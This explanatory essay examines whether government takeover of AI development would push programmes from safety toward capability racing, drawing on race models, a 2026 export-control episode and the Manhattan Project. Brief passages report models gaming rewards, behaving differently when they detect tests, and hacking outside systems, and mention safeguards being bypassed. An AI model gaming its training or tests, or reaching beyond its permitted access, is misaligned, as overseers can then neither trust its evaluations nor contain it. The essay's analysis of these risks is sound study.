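# Mission drift when governments take over AI development

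## What the worry is and what a government takeover would mean

Some people worry that a state artificial intelligence (AI) programme justified by rivalry between states, usually the United States and China, will start with careful safety research and drift into working mainly on more powerful systems and an advantage over the rival. This worry is a reply to the argument that government control would make AI safer, because a government can impose tests, guard secrets and halt a dangerous project in ways that a company under commercial pressure may not. Governments have drawn close to the companies that build advanced AI, and some politicians and researchers want them to go further, as far as state direction or ownership.

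The worry rests on four claims of fact:

1. Rivalry raises the value of speed.
2. The state rewards visible advantage more than safety.
3. Secrecy removes outside criticism.
4. Safety staff lose money, independence or authority.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that building very capable AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a party that prizes arriving first has a reason to take time and money from safety work. Racing also promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. These effects can begin even if people only believe there is a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States, but they note that American critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the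 danger of losing ground.

The claim about rewards is a guess that officials gain more from a record-breaking model, which they can show off, than from preventing an accident, which the public never sees. It is easier to check whether safety staff lose out, because changes in their budget, headcount and power to stop a release can be traced. Racing and secrecy also don't have to weaken safety work. A state might race hard and still give its safety office a veto, or keep a programme secret while paying capable critics inside it to find fault.

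### Mission drift and goal displacement

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from its stated purpose, without an open decision to change that purpose. Suppose a government founds a laboratory to study whether people can keep powerful AI models under control. The laboratory drifts if its charter stays the same while the new posts, larger grants and promotions go, year after year, to people who make models stronger. If the legislature instead votes to make it a weapons laboratory, that is an open change of policy, which voters can object to. If the laboratory keeps studying control but gets the answer wrong, it has failed at its mission but has not drifted. Real cases are often mixed, because a government may openly announce a new name or director without mentioning a larger change in the work.

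The sociologist Robert Merton described one mechanism of mission drift in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. Officials learn to follow rules because the rules serve some purpose, and in time following the rules becomes the purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

A lead over a rival could also become an end in itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety when the time came. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the government would consider safety an important goal. In Merton's terms, the lead is the means and safety is the end, and the danger is that the government never uses the lead for safety.

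### AI safety research and who does it

Safety research investigates whether a technology will fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. In AI, much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train a model partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rewarding good behaviour also does not determine why a model behaves well, so the model may act differently after training. Tests are an imperfect check because the most capable models can often detect them and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

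Other safety researchers measure models' dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons, and build safeguards against misuse. They also attack those safeguards, which is called red-teaming, to find jailbreaks, or techniques for getting round a model's restrictions.

Much of this work happens inside the companies. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its teams then spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outside testers therefore depend on a company for access to its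 unreleased models, and the company's safety staff have the same employer as its capability researchers, who work to make models more powerful. A government takeover would change both the employer and who grants access.

### Degrees of state control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes state control escalating through visibility, conditional permission and operational integration, with outright nationalisation as a last resort. This process is more gradual than the single-day seizure of a company that the word "nationalisation" suggests.

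| Degree | What the government gains | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports, knowledge of large training runs and computing clusters | Substantial, mostly through voluntary agreements |
| Conditional permission | A say over whether a company releases a model and who may use it | Exercised case by case |
| Operational integration | Classified versions of models, priority access to hardware, companies that depend on defence contracts | Partial |
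| Ownership | Shares, or full control of a company | No known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic |

The United States has not moved steadily up this scale. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and the government's visibility into these models now depends largely on voluntary agreements with companies, including an option for pre-release testing under a June 2026 executive order. Integration has gone further in some places than others. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on their military use.

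The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way, meaning that the state is gaining control over AI companies through access, contracts, licences and security rules while they remain privately owned. That describes the first half of 2026 fairly well but fits the second half less easily.

### The restriction of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials two days later about a report in which Amazon researchers described bypassing safeguards on the new model.

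An export control directive arrived at 5:21 the next afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both versions, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

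Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Amazon reported that the model had identified software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The technical findings favour Anthropic, but they are Anthropic's own, and the government offered no evidence or specifics to counter them.

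On June 26 the government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

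The US government took one of the country's most capable models off the market for 18 days, which it would not have done if it cared only about speed. Its stated concern, however, was who could use the model. It used an export control, a tool for keeping technology from foreigners, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the model's return as strengthening "America's leadership in AI". Nothing in the public account concerns alignment. Safety work at Anthropic gained some resources from the affair, though part of them were pledged to the government's priorities, and outside researchers had little to examine because the directive did not include its grounds. The episode was too short to count as mission drift, but it does show a state putting security against foreigners and hackers first when it intervenes in the name of safety.

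The Cairo Review expected the dispute to strengthen the case for formal review, clearer authority and mandatory reporting, but the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on September 29 was looser. Under it, each company will set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making industry self-regulation the official American response to a run of alarming safety failures.

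Officials met the signatories again on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an auditor by the end of December 2026, and a first board committee meeting and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. Anthropic had asked in June for a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, but the accord does not provide one. The government has shown that it can stop a model overnight, but it has left most of the routine checking to the companies.

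### Public equity stakes

Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have all presented government ownership of shares in AI companies mainly as a way to share the wealth from AI. In early June 2026 Trump told reporters he was interested in the government holding shares in leading AI developers, so that the public "becomes a partner with the companies". That same week Sanders had proposed that the top AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund. Altman had suggested government stakes to the administration as early as 2025, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*.

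In a *TIME* interview in the autumn, Trump said "I might" when asked about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He categorically rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. By December the government held stakes in 41 companies, including about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and Trump was reportedly considering one in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers need. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the holdings named in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

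A government can own shares in a company without controlling it. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the Intel deal gave the government no seat on the board. But a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries a veto over some corporate decisions, and the administration has used it to keep an unprofitable plant open. The terms of a stake therefore matter more than its size, and even a large stake would fall well short of a national project, a single AI programme under one government's direct control.

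Any stake would still give the state a reason to want the company to win. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank, compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams" in remarks to CBS News. The R Street Institute, which opposes all forms of AI nationalisation, cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates and begins to mistake their interests for the public's. Kahn was writing about public utilities, where the harm was high prices and poor service. His point applies to safety only by analogy, but the claim about rewards depends on the incentive he described.

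### Private companies also race

Companies do not offer patient, well-funded safety research either, so it would be unfair to compare state control with that ideal. Rendall and colleagues name market competition, along with arms races, as a force that could lead programmers to loosen restraints. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

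Companies also helped create the rivalry that now worries their critics. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a vast state project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, arguing that the bill would let China take the lead. A government that took over these companies would inherit a race already in progress, so the useful question is whether safety work would do better or worse under the state than under the companies.

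There are serious reasons to expect a government to do better than competing companies. It could end the race among its own country's developers, or hold them all to the same tests so that none gained by skipping them. But no authority stands above states to regulate a race between them, as a state can for companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes restrain a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond a single state's borders. A government that runs its own programme also loses some of its independence as a regulator at home.

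The public also sees more of AI development when private companies run it. Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, which leaked in September, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A classified programme has no investors, so it would not publish a warning like this. The value of this openness is less certain, because the public learned of the warnings inside OpenAI only after the hacking had begun.

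## Models and an experiment on how races affect safety

A race can weaken safety work even if every competitor wants the technology to be safe. Economists and political scientists have written mathematical models of how this happens, in which each competitor weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster. These models cannot prove that governments behave this way, but they show which conditions make a race dangerous, and a government takeover would change several of them.

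### How much safety a leading team gives up

A common starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

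Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The main result is easiest to derive for two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let L be the leader's lead in capability and s the safety level it chooses. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − L. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − L, so that is what winning would be worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes only if

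s − L > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > L/e. If the leader chooses a safety level above L/e, the follower will undercut it and win. Below L/e, the leader runs an extra risk that gains it nothing. It therefore settles on L/e, or on complete safety if L/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win by dropping just below 0.5. That would be worth nearly 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for staying behind. The leader would then cut its own level, and the cuts would continue until the leader reached 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. At that point the follower could win only by dropping below 0.2, and staying behind is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to cut further. The race then has an even chance of ending in disaster. If enmity were 0.3, the leader could choose complete safety with the same lead.

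| Leader's lead | Leader's safety if e = 0.3 | If e = 0.6 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

National rivalry plausibly raises e. A company that loses to a competitor loses sales, but its owners and staff still live under the same laws, whereas a government that loses to a hostile state may fear coercion or military defeat. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) attribute high enmity to existing rivalry and to technologies that would make the winner much more powerful. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

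But e compares losing with a disaster, so it also depends on how bad officials think a disaster would be. A government that expected human extinction might have a low e even towards an enemy. The lead matters as much as enmity. If a takeover doubled e but also doubled the country's lead, the leader's safety level would stay the same. This is close to Aschenbrenner's case for staying well ahead of China. However, the model assumes that a leader wants to use its lead for safety, so it always does. Rendall and colleagues questioned whether a real government would.

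*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the same model to show that competitors may be able to lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. Suppose the winner has to give half its gains to causes that every competitor considers only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.6 falls to about 0.33, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9. The proposal is for companies, and even a winning company might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. It would be harder still to hold a victorious state to such a promise.

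### Secrecy and the number of competitors

Governments tend to keep strategic research secret, and secrecy does not always make these races worse. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1, each with a capability between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster probability of zero if the teams know neither capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Teams that discover they are nearly equal in capability have a strong reason to cut corners.

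When teams feel less enmity, openness can be safer than secrecy. If enmity (e) is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. The model covers only secrecy about who is ahead. It doesn't address the worry that secrecy keeps out critics, because nobody in it learns from criticism.

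Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the first example, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent when the teams know nothing, and from 42 to 67 per cent when they know everything. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging groups to merge, and advocates of a single national project likewise argue that it would remove the race at home. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

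In these examples, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number called decisiveness, which sets how much a small advantage matters. In their formula, a state whose score is 0.2 above its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 10. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because when winning is mostly luck, cutting corners gains little and both states stay careful. Public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a state that finds it is far behind competes less hard.

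Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high near the end, when competitors know what they have to build. If they are right, publishing test results and capabilities could ease a race early on but intensify it later, so a government would have to judge which stage the race had reached.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a mistaken fear of being behind can speed up a state programme.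 It is weaker evidence about safety, because the example compares missile counts and does not show that American engineers took fewer precautions. Unreliable reports can also come from within a country, as with Altman's 2017 warning to intelligence officials about a vast Chinese AI project.

### When a state that is behind gambles

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, close races are the most dangerous when everyone's capability is public, because a small lead leaves no room for safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach the opposite conclusion for some races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, because the states in their model can wait.

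In one model, two states pass through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Deploying the most powerful version brings the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing the race.

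A state that is behind must either wait, and perhaps lose, or deploy technology it barely understands. It waits if enmity is moderate or the technology is unlikely to work, and deploys if enmity is high and the technology might well work. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before its rival causes a disaster. If the state that is behind catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which reduces the danger to both states. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race, where the runner most tempted to cheat is behind the leader but still has a chance of winning.

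Export controls and other efforts to hold back a rival therefore have an uncertain effect on safety. They could leave the rival so far behind that it gives up, or just far enough behind that it gambles. The effect of enmity is clearer, because in this model higher enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

Safety research can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, two states hold back from their most powerful versions when each deployment would carry a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If researchers cut that risk to just below 17 per cent, both states deploy those versions at every opportunity, and the total risk of disaster rises. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each one seems safer. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the states are already deploying dangerous versions, so making those versions safer reduces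 the risk. Even excellent research by a government safety office could therefore leave the world in more danger if officials treated each improvement as permission to deploy.

An agreement between states might hold without a higher authority to enforce it if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such an agreement, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

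### Gan's model of the final stage of AI development

The models above use abstract numbers for capability and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how many months a race might save and at what risk. Its model covers takeoff, the period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

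Three companies each divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research, with the safety share fixed at 5 per cent. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises with AI's capability and with how fast companies increase it, and falls as they accumulate safety knowledge. A slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer exposed to the dangers of that level. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

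The companies also compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth half the industry's value at the end. Arriving first does not guarantee the prize, but a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for every company, chosen to maximise their joint profits. The companies would do better by going far more slowly, even without counting harm to the public.

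| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Companies move faster in a race than under a common rule for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest, and each improves its chance at the prize by arriving earlier. Gan measures both effects by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff, and a total of about 1.39 corresponds to the race's 75 per cent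 probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, but a racing company requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 comes from preferring earlier profits, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to rivals, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

It is harder to say how much of the extra catastrophe risk comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent. If the race carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the average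 falls to 44 per cent, and the danger that companies impose on one another becomes the larger cause.

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The 69-month result depends on these inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or carries a catastrophe risk below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although they did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

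The direction of the result is more robust than the numbers. If the race lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule still lengthens takeoff to 84 months and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 4 per cent. If the race carries a 25 per cent risk, the rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent.

A government could impose a common rule on its own companies, and this is the best support that any of these models gives to state control. A voluntary rule would fail because each company would gain by speeding up again. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the catastrophe risk falls only to 57 per cent.

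But Gan's model doesn't include a foreign rival. A government that slowed its companies while another country raced might be in the same position as the lone cautious company. If it took over the companies to win, strategic advantage would replace the commercial prize and the reward for speed would return. Gan leaves verified restraint between countries to a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*. In another 2026 model that Gan cites, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, one obstacle is hidden capabilities, which make it harder for two competitors to keep to a slower pace.

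In Gan's model, open research would also slow the companies down. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also helps foreign competitors. A government worried about those competitors would probably impose secrecy instead.

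### Why the White House Accord does not slow the race in the model

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 agreement on audits and board oversight. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

In the model, a company that passes its audit still gains as much as before from speeding up, because this improves its chance at the prize while its rivals bear most of the added danger. Turning the accord into law would make it binding but would not change this incentive.

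Audits might still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising the share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 per cent at every company. The catastrophe risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. But risk compensation occurs among companies too, as they raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power by using capacity that had served customers. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect, because the companies race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

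Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the model's setup, in which audits never delay anything. If an auditor's report led a board to postpone a release, the audit would slow that company down. Gan does not model how well auditors and boards do their jobs, so the result is a warning about what the accord leaves out, not a forecast that it will fail.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

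In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. Their game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a model in which unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short, the prize is large and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off if all play safe, provided the setback risk exceeds 33 per cent. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Between those two levels, competitors copy the unsafe developers who succeed, and all end up worse off than if everyone had played safe.

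The experimenters recruited volunteers online and matched them in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a £2 prize, and tied players split it. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could then lose all earnings from the game. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The main analysis covers 338 participants, each of whom faced only one of the three maximum risks.

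The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and in the group with 90 per cent, although these figures lie on either side of the 78 per cent boundary. The researchers had expected more Safe choices in the 90 per cent group. They had also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

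The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups is small and only just statistically significant. People responded a little to danger, but many kept choosing Unsafe even though a player who always did so and won had a nine in ten chance of losing everything.

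The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The best supported is that players copied each other. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which also allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

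The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Without an adjustment for each player's first choice, the p-value is 0.113. In simpler versions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Even in the version that supports the title, the effect appears only in rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

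Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The volunteers were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no colleagues to object and no public to answer to. The copying effect fits the idea that one side's recklessness encourages the other's, but the experiment is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a rival state.

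### States as single decision-makers

All these models treat a company or a state as one decision-maker that chooses a level of safety and then carries out its choice. None includes an agency with internal politics, where a director wants a larger budget, researchers compete for promotion, or a safety office can lose its staff.

Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modelling domestic politics. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, based on research showing that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy therefore chooses less safety when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. But they still treat each state as a single actor, so the model doesn't cover whether officials follow their leader's wishes or whether a leader hears about a danger that junior staff have found.

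The models therefore explain how a government could knowingly accept more danger to win. Mission drift happens without such an open decision. A president might sincerely want a high level of safety while the agency's budgets and promotions favour speed. The history of the US Department of Homeland Security illustrates this problem of internal incentives. The opposite could also happen if a safety office were independent enough to keep working carefully after the president began to hurry.

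## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1947

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Most of its leading scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany would not, but the work continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Some American officials want a similar programme for AI, and War on the Rocks cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for one.

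### The change of target from Germany to Japan

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that Germany might build an immensely powerful new kind of bomb. Many of the physicists who later worked on the American bomb had fled Europe, and they assumed German scientists understood nuclear fission as well as they did. Their fear peaked in mid-1942, when Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs the next year. Compton had no intelligence about German work, and the warning helped his case for expanding the project. At about the same time, Germany decided a bomb would take too much effort and stopped giving it priority.

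The US Army took over the American work in 1942, and General Leslie Groves became its director that September. Groves obtained the highest wartime priority for scarce materials. He also kept scientists to their own tasks and away from any discussion of how the military would use the bomb. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) traces those discussions through declassified records. The table lists them alongside what officials knew about Germany.

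| Date | Fear of a German bomb | Plans for the American bomb |
|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | Officials think Germany may be ahead | The committee overseeing the project favours a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific |
| Late 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere | The project chooses the B-29, a bomber intended for the Pacific |
| June to September 1944 | Secretary of War Henry Stimson describes the race with Germany in the past tense | Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agree that they might use the bomb on Japan |
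| November and December 1944 | An Allied intelligence mission, Alsos, finds no large German bomb project | Roosevelt asks Groves whether he could bomb Germany as well as Japan |
| April 1945 | Allied troops are seizing the last German materials and scientists | Groves writes to Stimson that Japan was "always expected" to be the target |

Groves's "always" overstates the case. The committee chose Truk partly because a bomb that failed to explode would sink in deep water, and because Japan seemed less able than Germany to learn from a dud. But the target was one item in a long meeting, held more than two years before any bomb was ready, and Makhijani calls the discussion a "blue-sky exercise". The choice of aircraft is also ambiguous evidence. A British Lancaster could have carried an atomic bomb to Germany, but the head of the US Army Air Forces insisted on an American plane. Roosevelt's question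 suggests that he had not ruled out Germany, although the only account of it is one Groves gave years later. Japan was probably the likelier target from 1943, but detailed planning began only in the spring of 1945.

The scientists knew none of this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, told Makhijani that he was "amazed" by the 1943 discussion and had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target. Bethe was speaking half a century later, but *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written at the time by seven Chicago scientists, supports his account. It gave fear of Germany as the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast.

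Makhijani (2025) argues that the project should have stopped in December 1944. Officials had several reasons to continue. American soldiers were still dying in the war with Japan, and a quick end to it would save lives. Groves also later said that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy since 1942.

There was also a domestic reason to use the bomb. The project had used enormous resources in secret, and members of Congress were asking what they had paid for. Harry Truman, then a senator, tried to investigate it in 1944 and was refused. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". A War Department official had already joked that if the project failed, Congress would never investigate anything else. An unused bomb would have been hard to present to Congress as a success, which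 supports the claim that states reward visible results.

### The scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist known to have left the project over its purpose. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Rotblat wrote this four decades later, but it fits what Groves said about the Soviet Union after the war. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he told a correspondent at The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave only after hearing what Alsos had found in Germany.

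When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a thick file and accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that conversations in it were invented, and the intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

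The ban kept Rotblat from making his argument to the people best placed to consider it, though he might not have changed many minds anyway. He found that of the colleagues who shared his doubts, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He wrote that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

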